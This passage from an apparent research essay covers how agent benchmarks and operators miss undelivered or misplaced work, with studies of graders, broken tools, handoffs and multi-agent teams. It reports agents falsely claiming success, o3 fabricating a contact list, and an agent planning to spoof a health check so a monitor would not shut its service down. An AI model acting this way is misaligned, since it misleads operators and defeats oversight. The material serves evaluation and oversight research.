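Much of this disagreement goes away if evaluators report existence and delivery separately. The **delivery score** would be the share of runs in which the result at the target passes the checks. The **existence score** would add the runs in which the agent's chosen result passes the same checks after someone moves it to the target. An evaluator could calculate both as follows:

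1. When the agent stops, save its final message and its whole workspace, including other branches.
2. Grade whatever is at the delivery target. A PASS counts towards both scores.
3. After a FAIL, look up where the final message says the result is. If it names no place, the run gets no credit.
4. Copy that result to the target in a fresh environment without editing it, and run the same checks. A PASS now counts towards existence only.

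An agent might then score 60% on delivery and 70% on existence. Better instructions or a final check might recover those ten points. The fourth step bans editing, so the evaluator can help only by moving things, which is consistent with most of the argument for strictness.

The method requires the harness to keep far more than the graded files, and a running service is hard to copy. If the final message gives the wrong location, a correct result gets no credit. That seems acceptable, since an operator relying on the message wouldn't find the result either.

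Other evaluators have split their scores in related ways. *Done, But Not Sure* scores the result and the report separately. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose separate scores for the function calls, the completion of the task and the verified outcome. *WideSWE* reports success for whole tasks and for single repositories. Its best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 42.5% of the tasks but fixed at least one of the required repositories in 83.3%. The second number shouldn't be read as an existence score, because if a feature needs matching changes in a sender and a receiver, a finished sender may be useless by itself.

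*WideSWE* also has a category called "recognized work without delivery", which covers agents that knew a change was necessary but didn't deliver it. It accounts for 52% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures. In most of those runs, there was no undelivered work to find, because the agent was still investigating or planning and hadn't written the change anywhere.

Shi and colleagues came closer to measuring the gap between the two scores. They defined a failure called "Wrong Output Location", in which an agent writes correct content to the wrong path, filename or range of spreadsheet cells. A judge would compare the required location with where the agent had written, and record this failure if they differed. But they marked the category as excluded and published no figure for it. To support an existence score, the procedure would also need to test whether the misplaced content is correct.

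Other people need to be able to check whichever scores evaluators choose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends saving the grader's input, criteria and decision together with the agent's submission. Someone who doubts a FAIL can then see whether the grader rejected the work or never received it.

Separate scores don't fix a grader that rejects right answers. The τ²-Bench agent that answered $708 would fail on both scores, because its reply was already in the right place and the grader's expected number was wrong.

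## Missing or misplaced work marked as done

People have less reason to recheck a PASS than a FAIL, so a false positive can go unnoticed until someone needs the missing work.

A grader can give missing work a PASS in two main ways. It may rely on a statement that the work is done, such as the agent's report or a tool's success message, without reading the state the work should have changed. Or it may read the state but check for something that would be true even if the agent had done nothing. Suppose an operator asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to Friday. A grader that searches the agent's final message for the word "moved" relies on a statement. A grader that checks whether the calendar contains exactly one dentist appointment reads the state, but the calendar already contained exactly one before the agent started.

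### A medical record that never changes

MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated electronic health record. Half of its 300 tasks only ask for information, and the other half require the agent to write something to the record. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, traced what happens when an agent writes:

1. The agent sends a POST request, the usual type of web request for submitting data.
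2. The harness checks that the contents are valid JSON, a common data format.
3. The harness returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully".
4. The record stays the same, because the benchmark contains no code that carries out the request.
5. The grader looks for the success message in the transcript and checks whether the request had the expected contents.

The grader uses only the transcript for 60 of the 150 writing tasks. For the other 90, it also consults the record, but it still grades the write from the transcript. It never reads the new entry back, so it can't detect when the entry is missing.

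The benchmark's developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper. But the agent doesn't see the paper, and its prompt and tool descriptions don't mention that writes have no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore object to the success message rather than the missing write. They consider a simplification harmless only if the benchmark discloses it where the agent can read it.

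The benchmark's paper reports success rates on the writing tasks from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. These figures measure a model's ability to compose the right request, which is useful, but no record changed in any of those runs. If the task was to update a record, every pass is a false positive, even though the agent did all it could.

The design could also disadvantage a careful agent. An agent that checks the record after writing to it will find no new entry, despite the success message. It might then resend the request or report a failure, and either could keep it from getting the PASS that a less careful agent receives.

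### Tools that do less than they report

The audit covered four benchmarks, including MedAgentBench. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools that are supposed to change something, comparing each tool's description with its code. They confirmed seven tool defects, listed in the table, and one grader fault, which was that MedAgentBench's grader relied on the success message.

| Benchmark | Tool | What it should do | What it does |
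|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Write requests | Change the health record | Changes nothing and reports success |
| τ²-Bench | `refuel_data` | Refuse to add mobile data to an inactive line | Adds the data and charges for it |
| τ²-Bench | `cancel_reservation` | Release the seats on a cancelled flight | Leaves the seats taken |
| AgentDojo | `update_scheduled_transaction` | Switch a payment's recurring setting on or off | Can only switch it on, but always reports an update |
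| AgentDojo | `reserve_car_rental` | Store the end time of the rental | Drops the end time but repeats it in the success message |
| AgentDojo | `invite_user_to_slack` | Send an invitation to an email address | Ignores the address |
| MM-ToolSandbox | `venmo_social` | Sort a list as requested | Ignores the requested order |

When an agent uses AgentDojo's banking tool to change a recurring payment to a one-off, it gets a message that the payment has been updated, but the payment stays recurring. If the agent repeats the message to the user, its report is false, though it had reasonable grounds for it. Reading the payment's details again would reveal the problem.

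Finding seven defects in 34 tools doesn't show how common such defects are. The team included MedAgentBench and τ²-Bench because it already knew of problems there, and no task in AgentDojo uses the car rental tool. The team later checked every tool that changes state only in AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 don't work as described.

The true number may be higher, because the team's automated checker detected only 11 of the 51 faults that the researchers planted in real tools. They had found most of the original problems by reading the code themselves.

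### When the state comes from a faulty tool

A grader that reads the state can still be wrong if a faulty tool produced that state. According to its description, τ²-Bench's `refuel_data` tool requires a phone line to be active before a customer can buy more data. The code for that check is commented out, so it never runs. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB and an $80 charge.

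To test whether the grader would detect a purchase made on a suspended line, the team took the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks that use this tool and added a step that suspends the line before the purchase and another that reactivates it afterwards. All 1,120 runs passed with the original tool and failed once the team repaired it to refuse the purchase, so the grader had been passing runs that depended on the defect.

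The FAILs with the repaired tool seem reasonable, since the customer asked for more data and didn't get it. The PASSes are the problem, because the grader checks only how much data the line received and can't distinguish a permitted purchase from a forbidden one.

This experiment shows that the grader can be wrong, but it doesn't measure how often. The researchers wrote these action sequences themselves, and none of the benchmark's reference solutions includes buying data for an inactive line. The 1,120 tasks also come from a file of 2,285 generated tasks, while the standard telecom test uses only about 114. The team reported its findings to the maintainers of MedAgentBench, τ²-Bench and AgentDojo in September 2026.

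### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench, the 2024 predecessor of τ²-Bench, tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The agent should look up the booking, recognise this and refuse.

As in τ²-Bench, the grader compared databases and sometimes checked the agent's messages for required text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so when the agent was supposed to refuse and the task required no particular text, an agent that immediately returned an empty response also passed.

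Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured the effect with two agents that made no attempt to help the customer:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Shop tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty response | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs the whole database | 40% | 9.6% |

The agent that output the database gained a little because its text happened to include some of the required answers. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the agent that did nothing.

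Other models scored even lower. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that on 50 of the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 passed only 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. An agent that attempts the tasks can score below one that does nothing because it may make a change that it should have refused. These scores therefore combine the ability to make the right changes with the ability to avoid wrong ones, and an agent can get full credit for avoiding wrong changes without reading the request.

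The benchmark has changed since then. According to Barres, one of its developers, τ²-Bench came out in June 2025 and τ³-Bench in March 2026. Sierra, the company behind it, says in *𝜏³-Bench* that the newer release corrects wrong expected actions and tightens the grading criteria, but doesn't mention empty responses.

*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the new scoring rules in more detail. For 112 of the shop tasks, an AI judge can now check written statements about what the agent should have done, in addition to the database check, but only 40 of those tasks have any statements. The airline tasks still use the database check and required text, so an agent that does nothing would presumably still pass an airline task that calls for a refusal and requires no text. The 38% is out of date because some of the tasks have changed too.

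According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. The page also offers a subset that excludes those tasks.

τ-bench wasn't the only benchmark with this weakness. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's AI judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". The trial run with a do-nothing agent that Harbor's conversion instructions require would reveal both problems before anyone published a score.

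### How often failed runs come with a success claim

Outside benchmarks, operators often read the agent's own claim of completion before anything else. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such claims with the final state in two benchmarks.

In AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments, music and similar tasks. An agent can end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a status field, and tests then check the apps' data. Among 1,879 failed runs with a status, agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as "success".

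That percentage covers only failed runs in which the agent made a claim. Advani started with 8,190 runs from four agent designs. Advani excluded two of the designs because they never wrote "fail", so their status did not show whether the agent thought it had succeeded. Advani also excluded every run without a status, 3,120 across the four designs, because the agent had stopped partway through.

Using Advani's counts for the two remaining designs, the same 1,425 false claims give different percentages depending on the question:

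| Question | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many failed runs with a status claimed success? | 1,425 of 1,879 | 75.8% |
| How many success claims were false? | 1,425 of 2,014 | 70.8% |
| How many runs of any kind ended in a false success claim? | 1,425 of 3,510 | 40.6% |

An operator who has just received a success message needs the second of these figures, the share of success claims that are false. That share depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that usually succeeds could claim success after every failure, and most of its claims would still be true. The models in this part of the study were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and failed most of these tasks.

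The runs on the other benchmark, τ²-Bench, used newer models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of those, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures falsely claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

These figures are less certain than AppWorld's because the agents didn't fill in a status field, so Advani identified claims by searching the final messages for phrases such as "has been processed". A person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. A truthful claim about correct work also counts as false if the benchmark wrongly marked the work FAIL.

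False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check and change the phone's state, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only area where the customer could do this and it may differ in other ways.

### AI judges and confident endings

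Advani also tested whether AI judges could recognise false success claims by reading the transcript. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 295 τ²-Bench runs under several sets of instructions. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which measures how well a judge separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

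The judges seemed to treat a confident ending as evidence of success. They rated runs with words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whether or not the work was done. Removing the final message helped some judges slightly.

A simple statistical model trained on the words in the transcripts did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. An operator who reviewed the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best AI judge. Half of the runs the statistical model flagged would be false alarms.

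The statistical model changed its verdict on 10 of 50 honest failure reports after GPT-4o rewrote their endings to sound successful. Advani recommends using the statistical model only to select runs for review, and checking the state directly where mistakes would be serious.

The AI judges in this comparison were older models that could read the transcript but not query the database, so the result doesn't show that AI judges are useless. A judge that can open the customer's booking can check the booking itself instead of guessing from the agent's tone.

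### Unfaithful reports in real coding sessions

The benchmark studies compare a single claim of success with a single result, while reports from real coding work usually contain many claims, some true and some false. Besides the individual cases of misdirected work described earlier, Yang and colleagues measured how common false or unsupported claims are in such reports.

The study used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. Of 500 randomly chosen sessions, 467 had a report available, and the study took one from each. It excluded 16 reports as out of scope and another 16 that could not be decided, leaving 435.

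One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

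The 37% covers any report with a false statement, whether the statement concerns a minor detail or the whole task. It isn't a failure rate, since a report can misdescribe successful work. The true share of affected reports may be higher, because the researchers didn't count claims they couldn't resolve as unfaithful. The developers all chose to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

The team sorted 339 claims from the cases that users had challenged to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. Twelve (3.5%) credited real work to the wrong state of an artifact, as when an agent said its fix was in a pull request that had already merged. That share doesn't apply to the 435 reports, which came from a separate random sample of sessions.

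It also understates how often misplaced work was involved. In another 13 claims, agents credited work to the wrong object. In one case, a user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card in the interface. The agent edited a list on the Settings page instead, then reported that the message would appear on the card.

A further 110 claims overstated how complete the work was. Some involved undelivered or misplaced work, including the merge that an agent pushed to the wrong repository. In another case, an agent updated a form so that users could pick a domain from a dropdown menu and reported, "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. The study doesn't report how many of the 110 involved undelivered or misplaced work, so the total share of misplaced work is unknown.

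Sorting out a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the averages; the medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. These times exclude time the user spent reading, thinking or testing, so the user may have spent much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of the messages examined from these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions, though some of the dissatisfaction was probably with the faulty software rather than the report.

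### A detector and its false alarms

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. Its instructions draw on the patterns they had found, such as evidence from another version of the code. The baseline used the same model and records, but its only instruction was to find unfaithful claims in the report.

The team tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

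| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims detected | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one score, giving equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. The overall score improved, but the second row is probably more useful to an operator. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, while the baseline missed two in five.

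About one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms was false. In one case, an agent had reported that installing a project's packages created `package-lock.json`. The file hadn't existed before, the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The human reviewers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

That alarm was wrong by the study's rules, but checking for the file is reasonable when it is what the operator needs, and it takes only a second. If the detector required such proof for every routine side effect, though, operators would soon start ignoring its alarms.

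FaithDetector reads only what happened before the agent's report. If the agent never checked which branch a pull request tracks, the records may not show that its push went to the wrong one. The detector could still flag the claim as unsupported, but someone would have to look at the pull request to find out whether the work had arrived. The researchers also warn that their labels and the detector may share some errors.

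### What agents leave out of their summaries

A report can also mislead an operator by omitting the one action that went wrong, even if every statement in it is true. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied omissions in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues used the same collection, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about coding agents in general.

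A final report could be matched to a log of the agent's actions in 5,115 sessions. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. When an AI model tried to reconstruct the types of actions from the report alone, it scored 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Most omissions are probably harmless, such as leaving out the 40 files an agent opened while looking for a bug. But the measure gives the same weight to opening a file as to pushing a branch, so it can't show how often reports omit where the work went. An incomplete report is also a weak warning sign, since reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

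The study also found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. This may be more relevant to misplaced work, because an agent that planned to push to one branch but used another might report the planned branch. The study didn't test this directly, because it compared only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

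The researchers also tried to measure how many claims the logs supported, but their method failed its validation check. They had used an AI model to classify each claim by whether any action in the log supported it. When they checked 99 of the claims by hand, they agreed with the model on only 56%. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model had classified 67% of the claims as supported, while the researchers classified only 36% that way.

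Because of the failed check, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues' similar figure of 37.24% is a share of reports, not claims, and comes from human labels. The failed check affects the omission result less. The model also helped match claims to actions, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that its leniency would make reports look more complete than they were.

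Some of the claims checked by hand were about delivery. One agent reported, "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local", but its log contained no push and ended with commands that only display changes. Another reported that it had created pull request 117, but in that session's log it only inspected automatic test runs and read files. GitHub assigns those numbers, so the pull request may already have existed, perhaps from an earlier session. Only GitHub can show whether it exists and what it contains.

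## Work that other agents cannot see or find

A team of agents has more places to leave a result than a single agent, and each member can look in only some of them. Suppose four agents share the calendar project. A lead agent divides up the work and reports to the operator, one helper fixes the wrong-day bug, and two others do other tasks. The finished fix could be on the first helper's own machine, or in a worktree that the other agents have no reason to open. The only record of where it is could be in that helper's private memory, the notes it keeps for its own later sessions. If the lead reads only a short summary from each helper, it can also miss a fix that the summary leaves out.

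Like worktrees, separate machines keep agents from disturbing each other's files. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, uses separate machines for this reason. But separated agents can lose track of each other's work in several ways, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

| Situation | What a colleague finds | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague can't reach the work | An error, or nothing | Copying the work to a shared place |
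| The colleague could reach the work but doesn't know about it | Nothing, because it doesn't look | A message or delivery manifest saying where the work is |
| Another agent has overwritten the work | A different version, or nothing | A copy saved beforehand |

### Work that stays on one machine

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from competing companies have pursued shared goals since April 2025. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith explains that each agent has its own Linux computer and its own memory. The agents talk in a group chat and keep their projects in a shared GitHub organisation.

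In January 2026, the agents compiled a knowledge base about the project's recent history. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes how a checked archive of the entries got stuck on the machine of one agent, DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents tried three ways to move it:

1. They tried to download it from a web server on DeepSeek's machine, but the network isolation blocked the connection.
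2. They considered Google Drive, but DeepSeek works only with text and couldn't manage the upload.
3. DeepSeek converted the archive to text and began posting it in the chat in 12 parts. The chat cut off the first part because it was too long, so nobody could rebuild the file.

The day ended with the archive still on DeepSeek's machine and several colleagues waiting to decode it.

The same summary reports that agents repeatedly found they couldn't open each other's "localhost" servers. Localhost is the name a computer uses for itself. An agent that builds a website and opens `http://localhost:8000` sees the site, but a colleague who opens that address contacts its own computer instead. The colleague will probably get an error, or may see a different site that it is running. The agent that built the site can't catch the problem by testing the link, because the link works on its own computer.

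Access permissions can cause the same confusion. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents spent two days in August 2025 trying to share a Google Form that only o3 could open, until a person found the right link. In February 2026, they disagreed about whether a pull request by GPT-5.2 existed. AI Digest reports that it did, but only logged-in agents could see it.

That February, other agents also quickly noticed a missing piece of work. Claude Haiku 4.5 had added Section 46 to a handbook near the end of the day, but apparently didn't notice that its push had failed with a server error. In the last nine minutes of the session, five agents independently confirmed that the section was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed it again at the start of the next session, and six agents confirmed that it had arrived. The agents could check because they could all read a shared copy of the handbook.

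These details need some caution because Claude models wrote AI Digest's summaries, which carry a warning that they might contain inaccuracies. Binksmith, who works on the project, confirms that the agents have separate computers and that DeepSeek is limited to text, but he doesn't discuss these incidents. He also mentions GitHub accounts for all agents and a script that lets DeepSeek use Gmail from the command line. If both were available in January, DeepSeek might have been able to push the archive to GitHub or email it, which makes the archive story slightly puzzling. AI Village's review, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes events in the experiment as "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often.

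The review also describes the opposite problem, a search for something that never existed. While the agents were organising an event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and convinced the other agents it was real. They lost more than eight hours to it. An agent that can't open a colleague's file often can't tell whether the file is inaccessible or doesn't exist.

### Work that nobody asks about

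Agents can miss work in a shared place if they never look there. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of AI Village, reports that the agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't point newcomers to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. Being able to search the project's history didn't solve the problem, because an agent has to suspect that something exists before it searches for it.

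*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a more controlled setting, using more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios that included legal work, customer service and contract negotiations. Each agent represented a different person or organisation and worked in its own container, with documents and passwords that the others couldn't see. The agents shared no files, but they could look up colleagues in a directory and message them. A lead agent submitted the final result.

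The study, published in October, sorts what went wrong into 20 types of failure:

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | The lead never contacts a colleague who holds a document it needs |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | The lead submits the result before a colleague has replied |
| Verification | 4 | An agent accepts a colleague's claim without checking it |
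| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent says it did something that it didn't do |

The numbers count types of failure, not how often each occurred. Shekkizhar and colleagues limit their claims to which failures happen, partly because they tested each model in agent software that suited it and so couldn't fully separate the model's effects from the software's. They also relied on AI agents to label the runs, although people checked the most important labels.

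In several of the types from the first two categories, useful material stayed with one agent:

- **The lead never asked.** In a legal task about market shares, a lead agent contacted none of its three colleagues. It then listed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet as "not provided", although two of those colleagues had them.
- **The lead submitted too early.** In another run of that task, a specialist had the expert report and prepared an assessment of it. The lead filed its memo before the assessment arrived, so the specialist saved the assessment in its own output folder.
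- **The lead didn't pass the answer on.** A customer-service coordinator asked a legal specialist for a decision about a discount and received it. It never sent the decision to the agent responsible for updating the customer's record, so the record lacked the approved terms.

The late assessment may count as undelivered work, but its correctness is unknown because the judge graded only the lead's memo. In the run where the lead never asked, the missing items were source documents, so the loss happened before anyone had done the work.

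Leads were much more likely to ask a colleague for a document if the task said which colleague had it. Listing colleagues in a directory often had little effect on its own. In 46 runs, leads using OpenAI's Codex software sent no messages, and none of them mentioned the listed colleagues. An operator may therefore be able to prevent some of these failures by stating in the task who has what, but that also makes the task a poor test of whether the lead can find out for itself.

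The share of runs in which the lead agent submitted while still waiting for a reply rose with the number of agents. Larger teams have more outstanding requests, and the message system gave the lead no way to tell whether an agent was still working or stuck.

A grader may not notice these failures. An AI judge scored the legal work by the share of criteria it met, and a lead could meet many of them using only its own files. The memo filed without the specialist's assessment scored 0.95 out of 1, and the one that wrongly listed documents as "not provided" scored 0.75. A grader can measure what a team adds only if some of the criteria depend on material the lead doesn't have.

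Important information may not come out even when agents discuss a decision openly. One experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running the other models did so in 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

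This experiment involved facts rather than finished work, but an agent that has fixed the calendar bug on a side branch also has decisive information that the others lack. It has to mention the branch, and if the others have already agreed on another plan, they have to take the information seriously.

### Taking over another agent's work

An agent that finds the right folder still has to work out what the changes are for and whether they are finished. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures how much effort this takes when one coding agent replaces another partway through a task.

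The experiment used 75 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a first agent running Qwen3.6-27B. KC and Budathoki froze the project at up to three moments in each run: after the first edit to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after the first edit made in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the third moment, so there were 181 interruption points in total.

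A second agent then took over from each point. It always received the original task and the project's files in their current state. KC and Budathoki varied what else it received:

- nothing;
- the full log of the first agent's actions;
- a free-form summary of that log;
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test result and the remaining uncertainties.

This produced 724 takeovers for each of three successor models. The table gives the median number of events (the successor's actions and the responses to them), followed by the share of tasks solved.

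| Successor | Files only | Files and full log | Files and summary | Files and structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99; 46.4% | 41; 52.5% | 53; 51.4% | 55; 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49; 42.5% | 21; 49.2% | 33; 44.2% | 39; 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175; 34.3% | 73; 49.2% | 123; 43.6% | 125; 44.8% |

Logs and notes cut the number of events by 20–59% and prompt tokens, the amount of text the model had to read over the whole takeover, by 42–63%. A typical opening prompt was 87,000 characters with the full log, compared with about 10,000 with the notes. The full log still reduced total reading because the successor repeated fewer searches and tests. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

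The effect on tasks solved was smaller and less consistent. The full log helped all three models. Both kinds of notes clearly helped Devstral, but the gains for Qwen and Gemma were only 1 to 5 percentage points and could be due to chance.

At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already produced a fix that passed the benchmark's tests. The successor only had to recognise this and leave the fix alone. Its instructions said the task might already be solved. The table shows how often the fix still passed after the takeover.

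| Successor | Files only | With a log or notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 88.5% | 91.8–95.1% |
| Gemma | 95.1% | 96.7–98.4% |
| Devstral | 77.0% | 93.4–98.4% |

Devstral lost 14 of the 61 correct fixes when it had only the files, but one when it had a summary. Work can therefore be lost even when the next agent has it open, because the code doesn't show which changes are deliberate or what the first agent has already tested. The differences for Qwen and Gemma are only a few runs each, so they are much weaker evidence.

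The structured notes included a label for the state of the work, which may have helped successors recognise a finished fix. But the label can't explain the whole effect, because the full log and the free-form summary preserved about as many fixes without it.

Notes can also mislead. In one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the first agent's changes had passed their tests. The successor using those notes failed, while successors with the full log or the free-form summary succeeded. All successors were told to check the notes against the project, but KC and Budathoki still found cases where they trusted a mistaken interpretation.

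The experiment probably understates how much effort it takes to find work in a team. The successor agents knew that another agent had been there, and they started in the right folder. A colleague who doesn't know about a branch might write the whole fix again. The three models were fairly small, though, and a stronger model might need less help to understand unexplained changes.

### Changes that collide or disappear

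Work on a shared server can also be left out of the project because it conflicts with others' work. Anthropic tested this by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team had a forum and a shared code repository. Some teams had no fixed structure, some had set roles, and others had one agent as chief executive, but these differences had little effect.

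As teams grew, the share of pull requests merged by the end fell, especially for the older models:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:** The share fell steeply. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but closed few of them.
- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview:** They merged most of their pull requests, but mainly by avoiding each other. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on.
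- **Claude Sonnet 5:** It also merged a high share, and its agents did more work on the same files.

Anthropic doesn't report whether the unmerged changes were good. They often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Some may have been correct and needed only a little work to fit together, while others may have been duplicates or mistakes. All the games were poor, including those by teams that merged most of their changes, so merging a large share of changes isn't evidence of good work either.

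Agents running the same model can also collide because they make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop". If two agents push unrelated work to the same branch name, Git normally rejects the second push. If the second agent forces the push, it replaces the other agent's commits on that branch. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

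In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents directly conflicting instructions. It told each to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents began shutting down one another's versions. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version report itself as "typescript" in a health check, so that another agent's monitoring program would leave it running. An operator who relied on that check would have been wrong about which version was live.

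An agent in this situation can follow its instructions correctly and still leave no visible work, because another agent has replaced its version. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

Agents can also destroy another agent's work even when their goals don't conflict. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a helper agent that added 25 drafts to a file and reported success without committing them. Its parent agent was using the same folder to resolve a conflict during a *rebase*, an operation that reapplies commits on top of a newer version. The parent ran `git rebase --skip`, which drops the conflicting commit and resets the files that Git tracks, and this erased all 25 drafts. Git couldn't restore them because it had never stored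 them, but the developer recovered them from a copy that the helper had left outside the repository.

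## Checks to make when work changes hands

A handoff check compares what an agent produced with what the recipient can see, before anyone accepts the work or records a verdict. A person or a script can carry it out in six steps:

1. **Name the delivery target before work starts.** Write down the pull request, file path, account or device, and whether the agent should also merge, send or release the result.
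2. **Ask the agent for a delivery manifest.** This is a list of everything the agent is delivering, with a location and a version for each item, such as a commit ID.
3. **Read the result from the recipient's side.** Open the pull request, inbox or database record itself instead of relying on the agent's message. This is a *read-back check*.
4. **Test the version that arrived.** Use a fresh copy, not the agent's folder.
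5. **Search the agent's workspace for leftovers.** These include unpushed commits, uncommitted files, other worktrees and unsent drafts.
6. **Record any difference** between what exists and what arrived.

The first step must come before the others because a checker who already knows where the work ended up can easily persuade themselves that it was the right place. The fifth step matters most when the target is empty or incomplete, since the checker can use it to tell undelivered work from work that was never done. A leftover isn't a reason to reject an otherwise complete delivery.

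### One pull request, step by step

Suppose an operator asks an agent to fix the wrong-day bug in pull request 112 of the repository `acme/calendar`, without merging it. Before the agent starts, the operator looks up where the pull request gets its changes, using GitHub's command-line tool:

```
gh pr view 112 --repo acme/calendar \
  --json state,headRepositoryOwner,headRefName,headRefOid
```

The output shows that the pull request is open and that its changes come from the branch `fix-wrong-day` in the user dana's fork, so that branch is the delivery target. The ID of its latest commit begins with `91c3e08`. If the ID is still the same when the agent finishes, no new commits have arrived.

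The agent later submits this manifest:

```
target:  acme/calendar, pull request 112
commit:  4e1c9a7
files:   dates.py, timezones.py
tests:   36 passed
```

The checker runs the first command again. The pull request is still open and its head is now `4e1c9a7`, so the commit has arrived. This comparison would have exposed the merge that an agent pushed to the main repository instead of a contributor's fork. The checker then downloads the pull request into an empty folder and tests it:

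```
git clone https://github.com/acme/calendar.git check
cd check
git fetch origin pull/112/head
git checkout --detach FETCH_HEAD
git rev-parse HEAD origin/main
git diff --name-only origin/main...HEAD
python -m pytest
```

The `git rev-parse` line prints the IDs of the commit under test and of main, and the checker saves both. The `git diff` line lists the files that the pull request changes. Here it prints only `dates.py`, although the manifest lists two files. The tests also stop with an error because Python can't find `timezones`. Either result is enough to block acceptance.

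To find the missing file, the checker searches the agent's folder:

```
git fetch --all
git status --short --ignored
git stash list
git worktree list
git log --oneline --branches --not --remotes
```

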